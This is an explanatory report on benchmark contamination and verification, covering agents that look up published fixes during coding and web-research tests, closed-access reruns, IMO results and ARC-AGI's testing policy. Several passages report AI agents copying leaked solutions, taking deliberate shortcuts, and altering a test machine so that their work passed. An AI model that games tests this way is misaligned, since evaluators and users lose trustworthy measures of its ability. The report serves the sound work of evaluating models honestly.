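The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls this problem "solution contamination." CAISI points out that it can occur even when a benchmark is newer than the model, so choosing tasks from after the training cutoff doesn't prevent it.

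It is easier to study whether a model looked up an answer during a test than whether it remembered one from training. The harness records what the model did, so a reviewer can check afterwards which pages and files it opened. A tester can also rerun the same model without that access, whereas removing an answer from its training data would mean training a new model. But developers of commercial research agents often show users only a summary and a list of pages visited, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. And a model rerun without access can still recall answers from training, as Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) acknowledge about their own test of this kind in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*.

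In late 2025, successful lookups still seemed rare. CAISI searched its old records of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that OpenAI's o3 had solved two with the help of newer published code, while four other models had solved none that way. Audits of newer models in 2026 found far higher rates.

### Cursor's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Cursor makes a coding tool and sells its own model, Composer, which competes with Anthropic's Claude. Its 2026 audit covered 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, at the model's maximum effort setting. According to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an AI agent read the problem statement and the full record of each run, without being told whether the run had passed. It judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs. Jain gives no error rate for the agent.

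Cursor then ran the benchmark under closed conditions. It withheld each project's history until scoring and blocked the internet, except for approved sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Cursor had a commercial reason to find fault with a rival's model, and Jain uses the results to recommend benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0%, and Jain accepts that the higher figure isn't a reliable measure of its ability. Anthropic had not advertised the 87.1% score. According to the software company Vellum, Anthropic reported 69.2% for Opus 4.8, which is lower than even Cursor's closed result.

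### Why most of the score survived

Opus 4.8's score fell to 73%. If the model had needed the published repair for every task where it looked one up, the score would have fallen to about 32%, so it must have solved most of those tasks again without the repair.

The published percentages set a minimum for how many of the looked-up tasks the model solved again in the closed run. Successful lookups covered about 55% of all tasks, other successes about 32%, and failures the remaining 13%. Even if the model solved every task in the last two groups in the closed run, they would account for only 45 points of its 73% score. The other 28 points must come from tasks it had looked up, so it solved at least half of those again. If it failed all the original failures again, the share was at least 74%.

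Dan and colleagues report that in another test of the same benchmark, a leading model copied published repairs on 351 of the tasks it solved. When GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, was blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, or 68%.

A model may look up an answer that it could have worked out, so the effect of lookups on the score depends on which answers are available. Without lookups, Tern, the invented model, scores 50 on its 100 tasks, of which it always solves 30 and never solves another 30. If only the answers to the 30 it always solves are online and Tern copies them all, lookups make up 60% of its successes, but its score is still 50. If only the answers to the 30 it never solves are online and Tern copies them all, its score rises to 80, even though lookups make up a smaller share of its successes, 37.5%.

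Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Deep Research 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam. For 60 of them, the agent visited a page containing both the question and its answer. Yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The same study reports that looking up answers inflated another agent's score by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. That estimate looks too high, because the agent found explicit answers to only three of the questions, which could have added at most two percentage points.

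The drop in score without internet access is a better estimate of inflation than the share of lookups. It can still be too small, because the model may remember some of the repairs it can no longer look up, or too large, because the model also loses documentation that a programmer could fairly consult. Some of the lost successes may also come from the benchmark's broken tasks, where the published repair supplies details missing from the description.

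### Effects on rankings

Closing access doesn't lower every score equally. Jain also reports results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark covering more programming languages.

| Model and effort setting | Open conditions | Closed conditions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
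| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 stays in first place, but the order of the other three reverses. Composer 2.5 leads Opus 4.6 by about three points under open conditions and trails it by more than four under closed ones. Subtracting the same amount from every open score to account for lookups wouldn't correct this, because the amount would have to differ for each model.

### Other closed tests of SWE-Bench Pro

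The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, tracks leading models' scores on a public dashboard. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a test that hides each project's history and blocks GitHub. All the models run with the same simple scaffold, which gives them a command line and no special tools.

Only some of its results were below the developers' own figures. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%, below the 57.7% that OpenAI had reported. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, almost the same as Anthropic's 51.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, above Anthropic's 53.4%. The result for Opus 4.6 fits Cursor's finding that closing access lowered that model's score by less than a point.

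More than half of GPT-5.4's shortfall came from the scaffold, however. The score rose to 54.7% when CAIS switched to Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and kept the access closed. For the smallest version of GPT-5.4, changing the scaffold added almost 15 points, as much as Opus 4.8 lost under Cursor's closed conditions. Isolating the effect of lookups requires running the same model in the same scaffold twice and changing only the access, which Cursor did and CAIS did not. CAIS also warns that more capable models may find ways around its restrictions.

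*SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a 2026 revision of the benchmark, does include a comparison for a single model. Dan and colleagues report that the revision blocks code-hosting sites, hides material left over from the tests and rewrites 102 tasks. With the leaks blocked, 186 of the model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Chance alone should change about as many results in each direction, so the 15 give a rough idea of the noise. The net loss is 171 tasks, or about 23 points if the comparison covered all 731. That is more than Opus 4.8 lost in Cursor's test and close to Composer's loss.

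Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, went further in their own revision, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642, and cut off all internet access except the connection to the model. They also graded every solution on a clean copy of the test machine. A few agents, unable to download software they needed, had altered the original machine in ways that let their work pass. Those solutions failed on the clean copy.

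Under these conditions, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the eleven systems solved 87.2%. These scores are higher than Cursor's scores with open internet access, but the tasks had changed as well as the access, so the increase can't be used to judge the effect of lookups. The best models can now pass nearly all of the repaired tasks without internet access. It is still uncertain how much they rely on memory, because the original repairs were public before the models were trained.

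### The correction to BrowseComp

Testers can't block internet access for a benchmark that measures web research. BrowseComp consists of 1,266 questions that a model must answer by searching the web. Searching is legitimate, but a model that finds the answers on a page about the benchmark can skip the research the test is meant to measure.

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected its published BrowseComp scores after improving the software that looks for such cases. The corrected *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the new check flagged 11 answers as unintended solutions in the multi-agent configuration, where one agent divides the work among several others. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and ran those 11 questions again, and the system still solved eight. Its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

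If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the score would have been about 85.9%. It used that simpler method for the single-agent version, where the check found three cases that the earlier software had missed, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. Both corrections lowered the score by 0.24 points, although one started from 11 flagged answers and the other from three.

The multi-agent version of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 flagged answers but solved only five of those questions again, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. One would expect this if a weaker model more often looks up answers it couldn't have found properly.

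Rerunning the flagged questions is fairer than marking them wrong, because it gives the model credit for what it can do without the leak. Either way, the correction covers only the lookups the tester detects. Anthropic's first check missed these cases, and the second may have missed others. The corrections are also much too small to affect most comparisons between models. On this benchmark, about 1% of Opus 4.6's multi-agent successes were flagged, while Cursor's auditor classified 63% as lookups for Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro.

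### Longer runs and more attempts

Every search gives a model another chance of finding a leaked answer. If one search in a thousand turns one up, a run with 10 searches has a 1% chance of finding one, and a run with 500 searches has a 39% chance. Anthropic let Opus 4.6 process up to 10 million tokens on a single BrowseComp question, and found that raising the limit from 1 million helped noticeably on very hard questions, which are also the ones where a leaked answer helps most. A multi-agent system runs even more searches in what most testers would count as one attempt.

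Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a model looks up the answer in one attempt out of five, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten attempts includes a lookup, and one can be enough to pass under pass@10. A majority vote gives only partial protection, because copied answers agree with one another while wrong answers often differ.

Cursor's results are consistent with this. On SWE-bench Multilingual, closing access lowered Opus 4.8's score by 4 to 5 points at its three lower effort settings and by 8 to 9 at the two highest. Jain adds that the model tried to find published repairs more often when it was instructed to keep working without stopping. However, run length matters only if the answers are online. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, an agent took an average of 16 steps on MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, and 14 on the questions from Humanity's Last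 Exam. It found explicit answers to about 24% of the MedMCQA questions and 2% of those from Humanity's Last Exam.

Jain concluded that newer and more capable models look up answers far more often, but the newest models don't fit that pattern. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks. It counted a violation only where the record showed a deliberate shortcut that affected the grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, the main kind of violation was access to the reference solution.

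| Developer | Model | Tasks compared | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The comparison covers only tasks that the models passed, which could have exaggerated the recent fall, since a model that stops copying may fail a task, and that task is then not counted. But on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67%. A more serious problem is that Luo and colleagues used existing records in which not all models had the same access to the internet and to project histories. The fall may therefore reflect a change in the models, in the test conditions or in both. Extra attempts can also raise a model's rate, because one violation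 in any successful attempt marks the whole task as a violation.

Claude Opus 5 also seems to look up answers much less than Opus 4.8 did. When Dan and colleagues left internet access on, 5% of Opus 5's runs contacted a code-hosting site. This comparison is also rough, because their tasks were clearer than Cursor's and no longer included the project histories.

### When looking up an answer is fair

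A programmer who finds a bug in a widely used program should check whether somebody has already fixed it. An agent that does the same saves its user time, and Jain accepts that some tests should allow it. But Opus 4.8's 87.1% may be too optimistic even for this user, because every task in SWE-Bench Pro has a published fix and most of the user's own bugs may not. For a company with private code, the closed score is the better guide, because nobody outside the company can have published the fix.

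CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* bases internet access on the type of task. CAISI now runs its coding tests entirely offline. In its cybersecurity tests, models may install software and use approved websites, because CAISI found from its records that models consult ordinary reference material during these tests. According to the paper, full internet access may be the most realistic condition for finding the upper limit of what a model can do. This matters for showing that a model is not dangerous, because a criminal using it would also be able to search the web.

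The test instructions also need to state the rules clearly. CAISI found that some of its instructions did not prohibit searching for published solutions. Others banned all further research on a software flaw, although human specialists routinely download the program's code to study it. When the rules are unclear, a score partly measures how a model interprets them, and a cautious model can score lower than a less cautious one of equal ability. CAISI recommends stating exactly the rules that the tester will enforce, then checking the records for violations. The tester can discard the affected runs if there are few, but the scoring system should fail such runs automatically if violations are common.

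Readers can't account for internet access that nobody has reported. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other testers ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify a setting, and CAISI discovered the difference only by reading the other testers' published records.

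## Competition results and solved open problems

Competition organisers keep the problems secret until the exam, so a model tested soon afterwards can't have trained on the solutions and is unlikely to find them online. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) is an ongoing benchmark that uses this approach, testing models on mathematics competitions usually within hours or days of each event.

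Balunovic and colleagues' results suggest that models do better on exams that have been online longer. After using human scores to adjust for the difference in difficulty between the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, they found that most models still scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected on the 2024 exam, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored nearly 60 points higher. But new problems aren't always original. They found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems already online, though most of these were easy.

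Using fresh problems also does not determine any of the other verification conditions. In 2025, three groups of testers gave AI models the same six fresh problems, but most of their other test conditions differed.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems with pen and paper. They must write full proofs. Each of the six problems is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42.

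In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points, the threshold for a gold medal. MathArena tested six public models on the same problems. The best scored 16, three points short of bronze.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | MathArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | experimental model | advanced version of Gemini Deep Think | six public models |
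| Time limit | two sessions of 4.5 hours | the 4.5-hour competition limit | a fixed number of proofs instead |
| Attempts | undisclosed | several solutions in parallel, number undisclosed | 32 proofs per problem in each of four runs |
| Selection | undisclosed | by the system, before it answered | knockout tournament with the same model as judge |
| Help | no tools or internet | past solutions and general hints | a published prompt |
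| Graders | three former IMO medallists | IMO coordinators | two judges, who saw anonymous proofs |
| Published | the proofs | the proofs | proofs, judges' comments, code and costs |
| Score | 35 | 35 | 16.0 for the best model, averaged over four runs |

OpenAI's conditions come from its own announcement, which *openai claims imo gold medal* reproduces. Google's come from Luong and Lockhart (2025), *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

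The two companies' scores match, but Google's model had a curated collection of solutions to earlier problems and general tips for IMO questions. Contestants also study old solutions for years, but they can't take them into the exam. Luong and Lockhart don't reproduce the tips, and the wording can matter a great deal. One contributor to *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, an online discussion, would call it cheating if the prompt for the fourth problem even contained the number 6.

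Google's grading was stronger than OpenAI's. IMO coordinators marked Google's proofs by the same criteria as the students' work, while OpenAI relied on three former medallists, who all had to agree. Markers have to judge how serious a gap in a proof is and how many points to deduct for it, and the coordinators were used to making those decisions consistently. The difference probably didn't change the scores, since both companies published their proofs and anyone could check them for mistakes.

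However, official grading covered only the proofs. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's 35 points. But according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, an essay by the mathematician Emily Riehl, Dolinar also said that the organisation could not validate the methods behind the AI results. It didn't know how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. A note at the end of Google's announcement makes the same reservation. "Officially graded" therefore describes only one of the six verification conditions, the checker, though a reader could easily take it to cover them all.

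Progress is also hard to measure by scores alone because the conditions changed. Google's systems earned 28 points in 2024, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computers ran for two to three days. Google's new model scored seven points more in 2025, which understates the improvement because it worked from the official wording and finished within the time limit. That same year, the start-up Harmonic posted machine-checkable proofs for five problems. Riehl notes that the formal systems needed specially written versions of the questions and took days. Harmonic's proofs were therefore checked more strictly than Google's or OpenAI's, but its time limit was much looser.

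### What MathArena's selection added

MathArena's score of 16 already benefits a lot from repeated attempts. For each problem, a model wrote 32 proofs, compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and submitted the winner. Balunovic and colleagues repeated this procedure four times per model and averaged the results.

One of the judges read some of the proofs before selection and estimated that the models would have scored below 10%, or about four points, without the best-of-32 tournament. With it, GPT-5 scored 16.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3. This is only one person's impression of a sample, but it suggests that the tournament may have tripled the top scores. The judge also noticed that some rejected proofs were more coherent than the winners but contained more factual errors.

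GPT-5 came out after the Olympiad, so Gemini's 13.3 points is the best result by a model that certainly hadn't seen the problems. Running all six problems once cost about $54 for GPT-5, $108 for Gemini and $132 for Grok 4, which scored only 5 points.

Even whether a public model solved any problem depends on how one counts the runs. Riehl wrote that none of the five models tested at first, which didn't include GPT-5, produced a completely correct solution. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) credits Gemini 2.5 Pro with solving the third problem, based on the best of its four runs. Gemini averaged 5.0 points out of 7 on that problem.

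### Tao's argument about resources and reporting

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA and former IMO gold medallist, responded to the 2025 announcements by warning that AI capability can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and help the AI receives and on how its developers report the results. A task therefore isn't simply within or beyond the ability of current AI, he wrote.

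Tao made the point with an imaginary national team whose leader bends the rules. The leader might allow several days per question, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or let the students use textbooks and the internet. The six students might work on one problem together, with the leader steering them away from dead ends. Or each might hand in a solution, and the leader would submit only the best. If no solution was good enough, the team could withdraw without anyone knowing it had taken part. The students would still have written every proof, but a team that couldn't count on bronze under exam conditions might reliably win gold. *google and openai get 2025 imo gold* (2025) reprints the full text, which ends with Tao declining to comment on any self-reported competition result whose method the developer hadn't disclosed beforehand.

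The requirement to disclose beforehand mainly addresses entrants that withdraw quietly. Suppose ten companies enter, each with an independent 20% chance of a gold-level score, and only those that succeed announce their results. There is an 89% chance that at least one will announce a gold-level score, and readers could not tell from the announcement that each entrant had an 80% chance of failing.

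Tao later gave the example of an AI tool that costs $1,000 per attempt at an Olympiad problem and succeeds 20% of the time. Each solution costs $5,000 on average, but a developer who reported only the successful runs would make it appear to cost $1,000. The true cost is higher if someone has to pay for checking the answers, or if failures tend to repeat.

*google and openai get 2025 imo gold* accepts these objections but argues that they change little. Nearly all school students would score zero on the IMO even with extra time, teamwork and the chance to submit only their best answer, so a correct proof was remarkable however the machine arrived at it. The essay also treats parallel attempts as fair, because a company can run many copies of a model in ordinary use too. On this view, the undisclosed conditions matter mostly for comparing one model with another, and only within a fairly narrow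 range of ability.

This seems right as a defence of the existence claim. Nobody disputes that two AI systems wrote correct proofs of five new Olympiad problems in July 2025. But the range may not be so narrow. Epoch AI mentions a UCLA professor who claimed to have got gold-level proofs from Gemini 2.5 Pro with a different scaffold and no extra training. Nobody had independently verified that claim at the time. If it is correct, changing the scaffold alone can raise one model's score from 13 points, well below bronze, to gold.

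### Why the 2025 problems revealed little

Epoch AI raised a separate doubt about the two gold medals, based on the difficulty of the problems, which would apply even if the companies had disclosed everything. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated the difficulty of the five IMO problems that the AI systems solved in 2025 at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. He rated the sixth at 50, a level he calls "brutal" and had given to only two other IMO problems since 2000.

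AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. Deep Think had solved one rated 30, from the US national olympiad, in May 2025, and Google's AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. A score of 35 points was consistent with an ability anywhere between 25 and 50 on Chen's scale, and earlier results had already covered most of that range. Two problems rated 35 and 40 would have been far more informative.

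Epoch AI found the results interesting as evidence of reliability, because each system could submit only one answer per problem and all five of its proofs were free of logical gaps. No automatic checker exists for proofs in ordinary language, so the systems had to check their own arguments. OpenAI's model also submitted nothing for the sixth problem. Alexander Wei, one of its developers, said it had recognised that it had no correct solution.

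However, either system may have discarded many drafts before submitting, and the samples are small. A system whose submissions are correct only 55% of the time would still get five out of five about once in 20 tries. Companies whose systems did worse also had less reason to publicise their results.

### Official testing in 2026

The 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai had more uniform rules for AI systems. Technology companies received the problems only after the human contestants had sat the exam, and had to submit their proofs within a time limit, according to an AFP report carried by GMA Network. The Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) said that the rules also banned all human intervention during the test and that the IMO's organisers graded the proofs.

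Two systems, Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0, got full marks under these rules, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. The threshold for gold was 29 points, six lower than in 2025, which suggests that the problems were harder overall.

These conditions answer several of Tao's objections. The companies all had the same rules and knew them beforehand, and an outside body marked the work. But the companies apparently ran their own systems, so compliance with the ban on human help depended largely on their word. The rules also don't establish how many attempts went into each proof. Xiaohongshu used an agent-based system, according to Onlinekhabar's *चिनियाँ एआई मोडलले बनायो नयाँ रेकर्ड, गणित ओलम्पियाडमा शतप्रतिशत अंक* (2026), and 机器之心's *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026) credits a self-correction mechanism. Such a system may write and reject many proofs before it submits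 one.

Outsiders may eventually be able to repeat the test. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that the company plans to openly release dots-note-3.0, the lightest of three related models.

Other perfect scores soon followed, and many news reports treated them all alike. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) explains the difference. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported 42 points each for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. But Das had organised that test privately, and AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the answers, including those from Anthropic's own model. The four scores may well be right, but any that are wrong can only be too high, because 42 is the maximum. A language model judge that overlooks a gap in a proof would turn a 41 into a 42.

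Cline, a company that makes a coding tool, describes a more careful private test in *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* (2026). The graders saw each proof with a marking scheme and a reference solution, but not the name of the model. The models had no browser, only a tool for submitting a solution, and Cline checked the records to confirm that none had gone online. DeepSeek's result cost 12 cents, whereas a GPT-5 run a year earlier cost MathArena $54 and earned less than half the marks needed for gold, though the problems and procedures differ. Cline cautions that a result on only six problems is unstable and can change with a retry or a small change to the prompt.

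AI systems have earned at least two official perfect scores at the IMO, so its results can no longer be used to rank the best systems, whatever its rules. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence has gone further than the IMO in checking how AI systems produce their answers. Under its rules for a separate AI track (IOAI, 2026), a jury makes this check using public information or details that a company discloses in confidence, and the ranking marks the entries that passed. A model that the public can't use receives a percentile for reference but can't win an award, so under a similar rule neither of the 2025 IMO systems would have received a medal.

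### Open problems solved in 2026

An open problem is the freshest kind of task because nobody knows the answer, and solving one tends to support a clear existence claim. According to benn's *Brute intelligence*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture states that if a function is made of polynomials and a certain determinant calculated from it is a non-zero constant, then the function has an inverse that is also made of polynomials. To check a counterexample, one calculates the determinant and shows that two different inputs give the same output.

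Most results have longer proofs, which a proof checker can verify, so a reader has to examine only the statement of the theorem, though this still takes care. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy help from AI, produced a proof for a fluid with no outside force, which is a different statement.

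Two more famous problems were settled that autumn. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It predicted that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a puzzle about setting many variables to true or false so that a list of short conditions all hold, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. A single faster algorithm was enough to disprove it. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem in the negative. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (a space in which lengths and angles make sense) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself.

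Proof checkers have verified that all three results are correct. The results establish that AI systems can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but not how often they can do so. Estimating that would require knowing how many problems the developers tried, how many attempts they made at each, and what people contributed.

The developers have disclosed some details of how these results were produced. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent. It is hard to say whether this counts as one attempt or 10,000. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.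 *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it.

The two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are a little evidence of how likely leading AI systems were to succeed. If each company had had only a tiny chance, both succeeding in the same month would be surprising. So by October 2026, leading systems could probably find such an algorithm without extraordinary luck. But this reasoning assumes that the companies worked independently, and a company can concentrate its effort on a problem because it hears that a rival is making progress.

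### The dispute over prior exposure

Training data can't contain the solution to an unsolved problem, but it can contain most of the ideas, and so can a conversation between researchers. Buckmaster had been working on Navier–Stokes with Alpöge and hadn't yet published. According to Live Science and to KDnuggets's *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026), Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about it.

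OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, and the company says those prompts could not have influenced its model.

The proof is correct whichever account is right. The dispute affects the claim that AI agents found it on their own in 88 hours, since choosing a promising method can be much of the work on an open problem. The two accounts don't fully contradict each other, because someone can hear that a colleague is trying a certain approach without seeing the colleague's notes.

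Outsiders can't check the point about the prompts without OpenAI's training records. Balunovic and colleagues rely on a similar argument when they test closed models a few days after a competition, reasoning that developers need much longer than that to add new material to a model. The argument is weaker here because the gap is two months, though OpenAI would know what it had trained on.

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Willison (2026) quoted Tao's warning that even a rumour about someone's research can now set off a massive AI effort on the same problem before the original project is finished. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. This would make later claims harder to assess, because nobody could say which ideas were already in circulation.

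### The missing denominator

At the end of July 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. There had been no progress on the main result of any of them for at least ten years. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model had solved each one for less than $2,000. OpenAI released a paper, machine-checkable formal proofs, and an account of how the model found the solutions. A language model had reconstructed this account from unpublished reasoning. Willison (2026) considered the release decently transparent but asked for the prompts, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

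Without knowing how many problems OpenAI tried, readers can't estimate what it would cost to solve a problem of their own. If OpenAI tried only these ten, each solution cost at most $2,000. If it tried 1,000 at the same price, it spent up to $2 million, or up to $200,000 per solution, and a mathematician who spent up to $2,000 on one problem would have a 1% chance of getting a solution. Readers can't tell from the published proofs which case is true, because the proofs would be the same in both. The $2,000 figure also isn't exactly what OpenAI spent, because OpenAI calculated it from the token prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

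In a March 2026 interview (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Terence Tao*, 2026), Tao put the success rate of AI tools on individual research problems at about 1% to 2%. Developers can still collect an impressive list of results at that rate by running the tools on a very large number of problems. Tao saw this breadth as the strength of AI, and depth on a single hard problem as the strength of human mathematicians. Astra is newer than the tools Tao had in mind, and the later results suggest that the rate has risen, but we can't tell from a list of successes by how much.

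Some projects do publish their failures. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a Gemini-based system on 700 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. They resolved 13 of them, or 1.9%, which agrees well with Tao's estimate. For eight of the 13, the system had found a solution that was already in the literature. The other five solutions, 0.7% of the 700, appear to be new.

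Both rates are accurate, but they are useful for different purposes. An old solution is as good as a new one for someone who wants the answer to an Erdős problem, but someone judging whether AI can do original mathematics should count only the five. Even these may be weak evidence about famous problems, because Feng and colleagues concluded that many of the questions had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty.

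The number of problems attempted is also clear when somebody else chooses them. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians published *First Proof*, which contained ten questions from their own research. They had solved all ten but kept the answers encrypted for about a week while AI developers tried the questions. Google DeepMind's Aletheia system solved six by majority expert verdict, though the experts disagreed about one of the six. OpenAI initially thought six of its own solutions were probably correct, but withdrew one after other mathematicians examined it. For some questions, its staff had picked the best of several attempts.

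## ARC-AGI, a benchmark with graded verification

The ARC Prize Foundation is a non-profit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. It tests new models on its ARC-AGI benchmarks all year round under a published policy, whereas the organisers of the Mathematical Olympiad and of *First Proof* set their conditions for one event at a time. The foundation treats results differently depending on who ran the test and how secret the tasks were. It has also tested some models under more than one set of conditions, so its records show how much the conditions can change a score.

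### The tasks

ARC Prize tries to write tasks that are easy for people but impossible to prepare for. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker must work it out and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule. Test-takers may submit two answers for each new grid (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), so these scores are slightly more generous than pass@1.

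ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions, not even a goal, and takes one action per turn. ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that ten members of the public tried each game. ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished on first sight.

A model scores higher when it finishes a level in fewer actions. For each level of a game, ARC Prize divides a typical human's number of actions by the model's and squares the result. A model that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason at length before each one without losing points.

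The human standard changed soon after the launch. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the original rules compared models with the second-best of the ten players. By April, ARC Prize was using the median of the players who had finished the level. If the second-best player took 10 actions and the median player took 15, a model that took 30 would score 11% under the first rule and 25% under the second.

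### Four grades of result

ARC Prize's results fall into four verification grades.

| Grade | Who runs the test | Tasks in ARC-AGI-3 | How the tasks could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community result | whoever submits it | 25 public games | already public |
| Public result | ARC Prize | the same 25 games | already public |
| Semi-private result | ARC Prize, through the provider's servers | 55 hidden games | through those servers |
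| Fully private result | ARC Prize, on competition entries | 55 other hidden games | through the few partners who hold them |

The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts self-reported scores, which ARC Prize checks only in exceptional cases. To show how little a score on the public games can mean, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on all 25 by replaying human players' moves.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports the same score that ARC Prize has verified for OpenAI's GPT-6. But Strands, which makes agent software, presumably had no access to the hidden games. If so, it achieved its score on 25 games that anyone can study in advance, while GPT-6 was tested on games that its developers had never seen.

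The more trustworthy grades are harder for outsiders to check. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results only for the public set and gives just a total for the hidden sets. Readers can watch a model play a public game move by move, but they have to trust ARC Prize about the hidden-set scores.

### The testing policy

ARC Prize set up its verification programme because developers were announcing ARC-AGI scores from tests with different tasks and prompts. Its *Official Testing Policy* now covers most of the conditions described in earlier sections.

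To protect the semi-private tasks, ARC Prize requires every provider to agree not to keep any data it receives from ARC Prize. ARC Prize also leaves web search off, because a model's search could put a task online, and declares any other tools it enables. It still calls the set "semi-private" because the tasks pass through other companies' computers and some may leak over time.

ARC Prize publishes a result within 30 days of finishing the test, or within 30 days of the model's release if the model wasn't yet public. Sponsors can't delay publication. This rule largely addresses Tao's objection that an entrant who does badly can withdraw unnoticed. The rule doesn't cover a developer who submits an early version, gets a poor score and never releases that version.

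Several AI companies donate to ARC Prize, which discloses the donations. Donors get no access to the hidden tasks, and staff with a stake in a company must stay out of decisions about testing it. A panel of three academics reviews the policy, but not each result.

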